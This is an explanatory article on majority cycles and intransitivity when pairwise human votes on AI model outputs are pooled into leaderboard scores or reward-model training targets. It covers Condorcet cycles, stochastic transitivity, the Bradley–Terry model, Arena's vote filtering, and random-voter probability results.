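# Majority cycles and intransitivity in large pairwise comparisons of AI model outputs

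## From votes to a ranking: what transitivity means and where it is assumed

A majority cycle is a group of three or more items in which each beats the next by majority vote and the last beats the first. If most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no ranking of the three agrees with every majority. The French mathematician Condorcet described this possibility in 1785, and election theorists have studied it ever since.

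The same difficulty can arise when people judge the output of AI systems. Researchers and developers often compare language models by asking many people which of two responses is better. They then pool the answers into a ranking of models or a numerical score used as a training target. Voting does not guarantee that the pooled comparisons are transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. If they aren't, no ranking or score can agree with all of them.

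### The path of a vote

An arena is a public platform where users compare anonymous models by voting. The best known began collecting votes in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows responses from two models side by side. The visitor then votes for the better one, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they have a preference. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

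By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. None of them ranked all the models; each vote compares two models out of dozens, on a prompt the voter chose. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of Arena votes, notes that the public data it uses do not identify the voter and that one person may have voted many times. Anyone working from such data can see what majorities prefer but cannot check whether any single voter was consistent.

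Arena discards some votes before counting them. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that thins out heavily repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and another that drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). A third, added in September 2025, removes voters with statistically anomalous patterns. In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from one-model chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. Those votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a correction for each bias.

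This leaves a long list of who beat whom. Grouping the records by pair gives a table of win rates, where a win rate is the share of votes, excluding ties, that one model wins against another. Chiang and colleagues print such a table for twelve models. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of the time against an older GPT-4 over 2,564 comparisons, which the platform calls battles. There were only 30 battles between Gemini Pro and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The counts are uneven partly because the site deliberately concentrated votes on closely matched pairs.

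### Majorities, cycles and Condorcet winners

The simplest way to read a table of win rates is by the majority relation, in which A beats B if A's win rate against B is above 0.5, regardless of the margin. Here are three models from the table in Chiang and colleagues, with each row giving that model's win rate against the model in the column.

| | Claude 2.1 | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
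| Claude 2.1 | – | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.48 | – | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |

In the sample, Claude 2.1 beats Mixtral, Mixtral beats GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beats Claude 2.1. This is a majority cycle, but the evidence for it is weak. The three pairs were compared 744, 869 and 351 times, and at those counts chance typically moves a win rate by about two percentage points. A statistical test is needed to tell whether the cycle exists among voters in general or only in this sample.

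A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item head to head. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) calls this a strong Condorcet winner, and calls an item that wins or ties every pairing a weak one. The three models above have no Condorcet winner of either kind, because each loses to one of the others. In the full table of twelve, GPT-4 Turbo is a Condorcet winner. It beats all eleven rivals, and its narrowest win rate is that 68%. A leaderboard can therefore have a cycle in the middle and still have a clear best model. If every pair has a majority and no item beats all the rest, there must be a cycle, because one can start from any item and keep moving to an item that beats the current one until reaching an item already visited.

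With three models and no exact ties, the three majorities can fall in eight ways. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. Larger groups allow longer cycles, but if every pair has a majority, a longer cycle always contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Checking every triple is therefore enough to tell whether there are any cycles, and twelve models have 220 triples. In a real arena, some pairs have never been compared, or have been compared too few times to tell which model leads, so checking triples may miss a longer cycle.

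### Scores and the loop condition

A leaderboard does not print the majority relation. It prints one number per model, and the number comes from the Bradley–Terry model. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Each item i has a score s_i, and the probability p that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

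p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equivalently, log(p / (1 − p)) = s_A − s_B. The left-hand side is the log-odds that A wins, which is zero when the two are evenly matched, positive when A is the favourite, and changes sign if A and B are swapped. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Some pairs meet far more often than others, so Arena gives less weight to each vote from a more common pair. According to Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, an AI model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the list.

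The fit can also account for influences other than the models. LMSYS (2024), the research group the platform grew out of, introduced "style control", which adjusts the scores for answer length and for the number of headers, bold passages and list items. LMArena's public ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes this extension, which still gives each model a single score.

Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported scores of 1527 and 1520 for the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in the week of 16–22 November 2026. Majorities at the top of the table are small. A seven-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, and by the same formula even the model in 22nd place, at 1488, should win about 44% of its battles against the leader.

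Arena publishes a confidence interval, a raw rank, and a rank spread beside each score. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own; the worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end exceeds its lower end. To compute the intervals, Chiang and colleagues chose a method that remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. The intervals measure how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting score, so a narrow interval is not evidence that a single score describes the votes well.

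The condition under which it does is exact. Go round a loop of items, from A to B to C and back to A, and add up the log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry the sum is

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

because every score enters once with a plus and once with a minus. The converse holds too. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states it as follows: if comparisons connect all the items and no win rate is exactly 0 or 1, then scores that reproduce every log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero. To see why, set one item's score at zero and work outwards, adding or subtracting log-odds along any path of comparisons. Two different paths to the same item together make a loop, and if every loop sums to zero, both paths give that item the same score. Altitude works in the same way. A surveyor who records the climb on each leg of a round trip should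 get a total of zero, and if the total is anything else, no map of heights fits the records.

The cyclic component of the data is the part of the log-odds that remains after subtracting the best assignment of scores. The name is misleading, because data can have a cyclic component without containing a majority cycle.

Counting free parameters shows how restrictive the loop condition is. As Fang and colleagues point out, a table of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, while Bradley–Terry has only n − 1 free scores. Twelve models have 66 win rates and 11 free scores, and a hundred models have 4,950 and 99. No one would expect such a restrictive model to hold exactly, so the open question is how far, and in what way, real votes depart from it.

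### The same formula in training data

Developers also use the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models on preference datasets. The items compared in these datasets are individual responses to one prompt, whereas an arena compares models and pools votes on thousands of unrelated prompts in a single cell of the table. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt with a response and returns a number. Developers fit it so that differences between these numbers predict people's choices through the formula, and it can then score responses that nobody has compared. Preference datasets can also draw on far fewer people. Chiang and colleagues list 143 annotators for Anthropic's HH dataset and some 90,000 voters for Chatbot Arena, although HH is the larger dataset, with nearly 339,000 conversations.

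When the items being compared are responses, a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with people comparing each pair. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can neither confirm nor refute transitivity between responses, but the reward model imposes it anyway.

In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which combine the two uses by ranking models with reward models that Arena built from its users' votes. The assumption of a single score enters once, when Arena trains the reward model on the votes. Arena then uses the reward model's output to rank the models being evaluated.

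### From weak transitivity to Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry is the strictest of a family of assumptions about win rates. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges them in a nested hierarchy, so data that satisfy one assumption also satisfy every looser one. The table below lists them from loosest to strictest. The last column gives an example that meets the assumption in its row but fails the one in the next row. Triples are the win rates of A over B, B over C, and A over C.

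| Assumption | Requirement | Case that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If A wins at least half the time against B, and B against C, then A wins at least half the time against C | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Under the same conditions, A's win rate against C is at least the larger of the other two | Four cars (below) |
| One score with some link function | Each win rate is F(difference in scores), with the same F for all pairs | 0.55, 0.52, 0.90 |
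| Bradley–Terry | The same, with F the logistic curve, so that log-odds add up | – |

Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition relevant to majority cycles. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, observes that it holds exactly when the pairwise preference relation is transitive. Every majority cycle violates it, and apart from exact ties nothing else does. Statisticians also recognise a moderate condition, between the weak and the strong. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines it as requiring A's win rate against C to be at least the smaller of A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C.

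Strong stochastic transitivity also constrains the sizes of the majorities. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. In the case where A usually beats B (0.80), B usually beats C (0.80), and A beats C less often (0.60), the order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, but A does worse against C than against B. A ranking can't show that A has particular trouble with C.

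A link function is the curve F that turns a difference in scores into a win rate. It must never fall as the difference grows and must treat the two sides alike, so equal scores give a win rate of one half. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, Thurstone's older model uses the cumulative normal curve, and many others are possible. Any such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. However, in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) use an example about cars to show that some win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but fit no such model.

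Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4. Suppose each car had one score. Since 6/8 is more than 5/8, the gap in score from car 1 to car 2 must exceed the gap from car 3 to car 4. Adding the gap from car 2 to car 3 to both sides shows that the gap from car 1 to car 3 must exceed the gap from car 2 to car 4. Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. It does not, so no link function can produce these probabilities from score gaps. The buyers are still choosing sensibly. They always take the more economical car when the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise comfort guides their choice. A single score cannot capture both considerations, even though the cars can be put in a consistent order.

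Leaderboards use score models, even though the weaker assumptions are much easier to believe, partly because score models give more accurate estimates from limited data. Thirty battles between two models give only a very rough estimate of the win rate, and a score model improves it by also using each model's battles against all the others. Shah and colleagues prove that under weak stochastic transitivity alone, no estimate of the win rates is much better in the worst case than one that assumes nothing. Strong stochastic transitivity does allow estimates nearly as accurate as a score model's, but the best of them are hard to compute. Arena says it uses Bradley–Terry because it is well proven for paired comparisons, efficient to compute and easy to extend.

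### Ordered data that break Bradley–Terry

An example from Lanctot and colleagues meets every condition in the table except Bradley–Terry. A beats B with a win rate of 0.55, B beats C with 0.52, and A beats C with 0.90. All three majorities are consistent with the order A, B, C, so A is the Condorcet winner. Strong stochastic transitivity holds because 0.90 is larger than both 0.55 and 0.52. A score model also fits exactly if C, B and A have scores of 0, 1 and 3, and the curve rises to 0.52 at a score difference of one, 0.55 at two and 0.90 at three.

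Bradley–Terry does not fit these win rates, because it requires the log-odds to sum to zero around the loop. The log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 0.08 for B over C and 2.20 for A over C, so the sum is 0.20 + 0.08 − 2.20 = −1.92. On the Elo scale, A leads B by 35 points and B leads C by 14, so A should lead C by 49 points and win 57% of the time. A's actual win rate of 90% would require a lead of 382 points. Ordinary voters could produce such numbers if B is slightly worse than A, and C slightly worse than B, in ways that most people overlook. Both of those contests would then be nearly even, while the accumulated difference between A and C may be plain to almost everyone.

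*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) distinguishes transitivity from additivity. Transitivity concerns the direction of majorities, and Bradley–Terry also requires their sizes to add up. Older evidence from outside AI suggests that additivity is often the requirement that fails. In a 1997 study of choice data quoted by Shah and colleagues, Ballinger and a co-author rejected every formula they tried that gave each option a single score, but they usually did not reject strong stochastic transitivity.

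Data can therefore depart far from Bradley–Terry without containing a majority cycle. A majority cycle always violates the model, because every log-odds around the loop is positive and the sum cannot be zero. But the size of the departure is a poor guide to whether the data contain a cycle. In the 2024 sample, the majorities among Claude 2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a cycle, yet the log-odds sum to only 0.16, about a twelfth of the sum for the perfectly ordered example. Giving those three models equal scores would misstate none of their win rates by more than two percentage points.

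The two findings also have different consequences for a leaderboard. If the majorities are transitive but Bradley–Terry fails, there is still a ranking that agrees with every majority. The fitted scores get the margins wrong and, as Bertrand and colleagues show, can even put two items in the wrong order, but a better formula could correct these errors. If the majorities form a cycle, no formula can produce a ranking that agrees with all of them.

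## How consistent judgments can add up to a cycle

A majority cycle can arise even when every voter is consistent. A win rate pools votes from different people, on different prompts, cast for different reasons, and each kind of pooling can combine consistent judgments into a cycle.

### People who disagree

Condorcet's example needs only three voters, or three groups of equal size. One group ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern for the data that developers use to train language models, with three people who each rank three possible responses.

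The groups whose favourites are A and C both prefer A to B, so A beats B with two thirds of the vote. The groups whose favourites are A and B both prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. The groups whose favourites are B and C both prefer C to A, so C beats A, again by the same margin. A different pair of groups forms each majority, so no voter belongs to all three.

Real voters won't split so evenly, and three items allow six rankings. The three rankings missing from Condorcet's example matter less than one might expect, because opposite rankings cancel. Someone who ranks A, B, C and someone who ranks C, B, A disagree about every pair, so they add one vote to each side of every contest. Suppose we remove such pairs of voters until no opposite rankings remain. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A exactly when the remaining voters hold all three of Condorcet's rankings and fewer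 than half of them hold any one ranking. Every three-way cycle among consistent voters therefore depends on the same pattern of rankings as Condorcet's example.

One person can produce the same figures by answering the same questions on many occasions while their ranking shifts evenly among Condorcet's three orders. They will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Psychologists have often treated violations of weak stochastic transitivity as evidence of circular preferences. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) argues against this practice because the test cannot distinguish circular preferences from changing ones.

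### Different winners on different prompts

In an arena, a cycle can arise even if all the users agree, because different models may be best on different kinds of prompt. Suppose every user thinks the best order is A, B, C on code, B, C, A on writing, and C, A, B on translation. Let c, w and t be the shares of traffic that go to code, writing and translation. A beats B on code and translation, B beats C on code and writing, and C beats A on writing and translation, so the pooled win rates are:

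A over B: c + t = 1 − w

B over C: c + w = 1 − t

C over A: w + t = 1 − c

All three exceed one half exactly when c, w and t are all below one half. If one type of prompt makes up more than half the traffic, the pooled majorities match the ranking for that type. If one type makes up exactly half, two of the models tie.

| Code | Writing | Translation | A over B | B over C | C over A | Pooled result |
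|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 65% | 75% | 60% | Cycle |
| 55% | 25% | 20% | 75% | 80% | 45% | A, B, C |
| 25% | 55% | 20% | 45% | 80% | 75% | B, C, A |

The models and the users' opinions are the same in every row. Only the traffic differs.

Complete agreement is an extreme assumption, and the cycle is much weaker without it. If the better model on each type of prompt wins only 60% of the votes, and prompts are split evenly among the types, each pooled win rate in the cycle is 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 40%, or about 53%. Detecting a cycle this weak could take thousands of votes.

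The three rankings produce the same pooled table whether they belong to three groups of people or to three types of prompt. If they differ by type of prompt, separate leaderboards for code, writing and translation will each show a ranking without a cycle. If people disagree about every prompt, separating the data by prompt type will not remove the cycle. Separating it by voter would reveal the disagreement, but the public Arena data do not identify voters.

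A cycle can form even if the prompts don't fall into types. Suppose everyone agrees on a numerical score for each response, and each model's responses vary in quality. A's responses score 2, 4 or 9, B's score 1, 6 or 8, and C's score 3, 5 or 7, with each score equally likely. A wins five of the nine possible pairings with B, B wins five of nine against C, and C wins five of nine against A. All three models have the same average score, 5. The numbers are from a set of "intransitive dice" in Makhijani and Ugander (2018), *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. A single score per response describes people's judgments exactly, yet the models still form a cycle. A cycle in an arena is therefore not evidence against training a reward model that scores individual responses.

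### Several criteria at once

People may judge a response by its accuracy, clarity and length. If they add these up with fixed weights, each response has one total score and their choices are transitive. Cycles become possible when the weights change from pair to pair.

A simple rule with this effect is to choose whichever item is better on more criteria. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using results from the evaluation suite HELM. They treated each metric as a voter that ranks the models. On the formal logic questions, three of the metrics gave these figures:

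| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Runtime in seconds (lower is better) | Answer length in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and runtime, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on runtime and length. The three metrics give the same pattern of rankings as Condorcet's three groups of people. The rule counts a lead of 0.16 in accuracy and a saving of 0.17 bytes as one point each. In effect, it gives a metric less weight when the difference between two models is larger, so the weights vary from pair to pair.

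Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but the criterion was easy to meet. They searched every set of three models with every set of three metrics out of six, and counted a subject if any combination gave a cycle. With 22 models, there are up to 30,800 combinations per subject. Three of the six metrics were runtime, length in bytes and number of output tokens. Runtime is not a quality of the answer, and on a multiple-choice test the length of the answer hardly matters to a reader.

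Whether the majorities are transitive depends heavily on the choice of metrics. In a separate analysis of 83 sets of models, the majorities were transitive in every case when all three metrics measured accuracy, and in 99.94% of cases when two measured accuracy and one measured runtime or length. The figure fell to 80.84% when one accuracy metric was combined with both runtime and length. The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, so any two of them usually agree and can outvote a third metric. The count of 51 shows that conflicting criteria can easily produce cycles somewhere in a large table, but not how often they do so when people vote on responses, since no people voted.

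Suppose voters choose the more accurate of two responses if their accuracy scores differ by at least 10 points, and the better written one otherwise. Response A scores 80 for accuracy, B scores 74 and C scores 68, while C is the best written and A the worst. Voters prefer B to A and C to B on writing, because each of those accuracy gaps is only 6 points. They prefer A to C on accuracy, because that gap is 12 points. These choices form a cycle even though every voter applies the same rule to every pair.

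All three win rates in such a cycle would be 100% if every voter followed the accuracy-then-style rule. Makhijani and Ugander prove a more general result for a model in which each item has three attributes and the item that comes out ahead on at least two wins the comparison. Even with random noise in every comparison, this model can produce cycles of any length in which every win rate is as close to 100% as one likes.

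### Differences that are easy or hard to see

Even when voters share the same values and never choose by a circular rule, their votes may not fit a single score. Xing explains this with a model of attention, in which the log-odds that A beats B are

default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The values are what a voter would assign to the responses after careful thought. Attention is a number, zero or higher, for each pair. It is large when the difference between the responses is easy to see and close to zero when finding it would take a lot of work. The default covers anything that shifts votes toward one response regardless of value, such as the order or format of the responses. The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine their options less closely when information is hard to obtain.

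With no defaults and equal attention on every pair, this is Bradley–Terry with all the scores multiplied by the same number. When attention differs between pairs, Bradley–Terry no longer holds. Suppose A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. A and B differ by one wrong line, and B and C differ by another. Both errors are easy to spot, so attention is 1 for both pairs. A and C are organised so differently that few readers compare them line by line, so attention is only 0.25.

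| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 62% |

The better item wins every majority, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 when they should sum to zero. The data therefore have a large cyclic component but no majority cycle. Whenever voters share the same values and have no defaults, the better item wins the majority, or ties if attention is zero, because multiplying a difference in value by a positive amount of attention cannot change its sign.

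A default that applies to only one pair of responses can reverse that pair's majority. In the table above, a default of 0.8 in favour of C whenever it meets A would lower A's log-odds against C from 0.5 to −0.3. C would then beat A with 57% of the vote, completing a cycle. If voters instead give every response in a familiar format the same bonus, and attention is equal, the bonus becomes part of each such response's score, and a single score per response still fits the votes.

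Uneven attention can also create a majority cycle when people disagree. Suppose half the voters rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. The first half notice the difference between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. The other half notice only the difference between A and C. Voters who don't notice the difference between a pair guess at random. A then beats B with 75% of the vote, because the first half all choose A and so do half of the others, by chance. Likewise, B beats C with 75% and C beats A with 75%. If everyone noticed every difference, all three contests would be ties.

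Some evidence suggests that people differ in the way the model assumes. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds of choosing correctly varied sixfold between participants. When participants looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same increase as for a full step in the quality of the match. Part of that association may arise because people look longer at an option they are already inclined to choose. The task is also much simpler than comparing two essays or programs.

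Votes alone cannot confirm the explanation. A win rate near 50% may mean that two responses are equally good or that voters missed a large difference. Many combinations of value, attention and default could produce the same table of win rates. Xing also reports a cyclic component in Arena votes, but acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters could have produced it.

### How strong a cycle can be

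Cycles that come from a mix of consistent rankings have a limited strength. Consider the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". A voter with a ranking can agree with at most two of them, because agreeing with all three would be circular. The average number of statements that voters agree with is therefore at most two. That average is also the sum of the three win rates, so

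(A over B) + (B over C) + (C over A) ≤ 2

If all three win rates were above 2/3, their sum would exceed the maximum of 2. The lowest win rate in the cycle can therefore be at most 2/3, and Condorcet's three equal groups reach this limit. The argument doesn't depend on where the rankings come from, so it also applies to a mix of prompt types with a fixed ranking on each.

*Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) gives the limit on the weakest link in a loop of n items as (n − 1)/n, which is 3/4 for four items and 9/10 for ten. If each item's value varies independently, as with the dice, the limit falls to 0.618 for a loop of three and cannot exceed 3/4 even for very long loops. Makhijani and Ugander fitted their three-attribute model to 25,000 matches between 35 characters in a fighting video game, where one might expect strong cycles. The weakest link in the most strongly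 cyclic trio was 0.59.

The limit on the sum also constrains data that contain no cycle. Since C's win rate over A is one minus A's win rate over C, the same inequality says that

(A over C) ≥ (A over B) + (B over C) − 1

If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time, by a form of the triangle inequality. Win rates of 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C exactly meet this limit. Their majorities follow the order A, B, C, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Win rates of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60 violate the triangle inequality, even though their majorities follow the same order. Condorcet's example satisfies the triangle inequality but violates weak stochastic transitivity.

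*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* explains that, for up to five items, if every triple satisfies the inequality in both directions, some mix of rankings reproduces all the win rates exactly. Larger sets need further conditions. Six items require 910 inequalities, counting the requirement that each win rate lie between 0 and 1, and eight require at least 488 million. No one can check the full list for a leaderboard of a hundred models, although checking the triples is still easy.

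If the win rates exceed the limit by too much to be sampling noise, no single mix of rankings produced all three. Some voters may be using a circular rule, such as the one that puts accuracy first and style second. But the win rates can also exceed the limit when every voter is consistent. The two opposed groups with uneven attention reach 75% on all three links, though every voter in them has an ordinary ranking.

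The way votes are collected and counted can have the same effect. If most votes between A and B are on code, most between B and C on writing, and most between C and A on translation, three models with the strengths described earlier will each win almost every vote against one of the other two. An arena could come close to this if its mix of tasks changes over time and different pairs of models meet in different periods.

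Excluding ties can also raise the win rates in a cycle above the limit. If the two opposed groups chose "tie" instead of guessing whenever they noticed no difference, only votes from people who saw a difference would count. All three win rates would rise from 75% to 100%. This matters in practice because 31% of the votes in the Arena dataset that Xing analysed were ties.

Win rates within the limit also prove little about whether individual judges are consistent. If half the judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half hold the reverse preferences, every judge's preferences are circular, yet every win rate is 50%. Measuring a single judge's inconsistency requires asking that judge about all three pairs.

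### Any pattern of majorities is possible

The limit applies only to the size of majorities. McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that voters with consistent rankings can produce any combination of pairwise winners. Even if coin tosses decided the winner of every pair among a hundred models, some set of these voters would produce majorities that match every result.

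The proof builds the electorate two voters at a time. To make A beat B, it adds one voter who ranks A first, B second and the other items below them in any order, and another who ranks the other items first, in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both voters prefer A to B but disagree about every other pair, so they change only the margin between A and B. Repeating this for each pair creates the whole pattern. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the construction uses 132 voters, and every contest ends 67 to 65. According to *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, a later construction by Stearns needs only as many voters as there are items.

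The pattern of majorities alone therefore cannot show that any voter is inconsistent, however many cycles it contains. Showing that requires the sizes of the majorities or repeated votes from the same person.

McGarvey's majorities are very slim, and Alon's *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* shows that better constructions can widen them only so far. Define the lead in a contest as the winner's share of the vote minus the loser's. For any pattern on n items, some electorate gives every winner a lead of at least a fixed constant divided by √n. For most patterns, no electorate can give every winner a lead greater than a larger constant divided by √n. Both bounds halve when the number of items quadruples. On a long leaderboard, most patterns produced by coin tosses must therefore include some nearly even contests, where a sample of votes is most likely to show the wrong winner.

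## How often cycles should be expected: random-voter models and real elections

McGarvey proved that voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majorities, but he chose the voters to suit the pattern. How often cycles occur in practice depends on how many people hold each ranking. Theorists usually start by assuming that voters rank at random, which makes the probabilities easy to compute, and then compare the results with real ballots.

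### Voters who rank at random

The impartial culture assumption is that each voter picks a ranking at random, independently of the others, and that every ranking is equally likely. Three items have six rankings, so three voters can vote in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle occurs only if the voters hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or the three opposite rankings, which give a cycle in the other direction. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 cases are cyclic, or 5.6%.

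Adding voters raises the figure only a little. It is 8.7% with 101 voters and approaches 8.77% as the electorate grows. If the three majorities were independent coin tosses, a cycle would have a probability of 2/8, or 25%. The actual figure is much lower because each voter has a ranking. Of the three rankings that put A above B, only one also puts B above C, so a voter who prefers A to B has only a one-in-three chance of preferring B to C. In a large electorate, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A approach a joint normal distribution in which any two have a correlation of −1/3. The probability that all three have the same sign, which makes a cycle, is

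1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877

The 25% figure is more relevant to an arena, where votes arrive one pair at a time, mostly from different people, so no voter's ranking links the three margins. Three equally good models would show a cycle in the sample about a quarter of the time. Among twelve equally good models, about 55 of the 220 triples would be cyclic on average, compared with about 19 if a large electorate had ranked all twelve.

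The more items there are, the less likely it is that one of them beats all the others (a Condorcet winner). In simulations of impartial culture with 25 voters, there was no Condorcet winner in 8.4% of cases with three items, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. Cycles are more common than this, since they can also occur among the items that lose to a Condorcet winner.

### Many responses and few labelers

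Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of calculation to reward models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted. The items are responses to one prompt, and the voters are the labelers who judge responses for a developer.

A reward model meets the paper's weak standard for "capturing" the labelers' preferences if, in every pair, the response that the majority prefers gets the higher score. The sizes of the majorities don't matter, so Bradley–Terry is only one special case. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. No scores can fit a cycle. If there is no cycle, one response beats all the others and can get the highest score, the response that beats all the remaining ones can get the next highest, and so on.

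To find how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues assume that labelers follow what they call the Luce model. Each labeler independently draws a complete ranking. Every response i has a positive weight λ_i, which is the same for all labelers. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and continues until no responses remain. The probability of ranking the responses in the order 1, 2, …, n is therefore

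λ_1/(λ_1 + … + λ_n) × λ_2/(λ_2 + … + λ_n) × … × λ_(n−1)/(λ_(n−1) + λ_n)

The theorem also requires all the weights to lie between two fixed positive bounds, however many responses there are. If all the weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture. With at least three labelers and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added. Under impartial culture the same constants work for any number of labelers. Under the general Luce model they depend on the number of labelers and on the bounds.

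The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. It uses an equivalent description of the Luce model, in which each labeler assigns every response an independent random waiting time, shorter on average for responses with larger weights, and ranks the responses from shortest time to longest. Whether a group forms a cycle depends only on the waiting times of its three responses, so the groups are independent. With three labelers and equal weights, each group has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle, the same 5.6% as before. The chance that no group forms one is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44% for 30 responses, 85% for 100 and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also form among responses from different groups.

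The proof treats four labelers separately, using groups of four responses, because four labelers cannot produce a majority cycle of three. A majority of four is three, so three labelers would have to agree with each of the cycle's three links, for a total of nine agreements. Each labeler can agree with at most two of the links, which gives at most eight. A cycle of four responses needs twelve agreements, and four labelers can provide exactly that many because each can agree with three links.

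### How far the theorem reaches

Liu and colleagues assume the Luce model, in which a labeler ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight λ as the score. The population that the labelers come from therefore has no majority cycle, and a single score per response describes its win rates exactly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel of labelers doesn't exactly mirror the population. These assumptions support a narrower conclusion than the one Liu and colleagues draw, which is that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences in full.

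Suppose three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, the first beats the second 67% of the time, the second beats the third 67% of the time, and the first beats the third 80% of the time. A panel of three labelers has about a 2.5% chance of producing a cycle, and a panel of 101 has less than a 0.1% chance. The theorem's guarantee weakens as the panel grows. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the proof guarantees only that each group of three has at least a 1 in 13,824 chance of forming a cycle with three labelers, and about 1 in 8 million with five. These bounds are very loose, but a larger panel does make cycles rarer when the number of responses is fixed and their weights differ. If the weights are all equal, a larger panel doesn't make them rarer, because every contest in the population is a tie.

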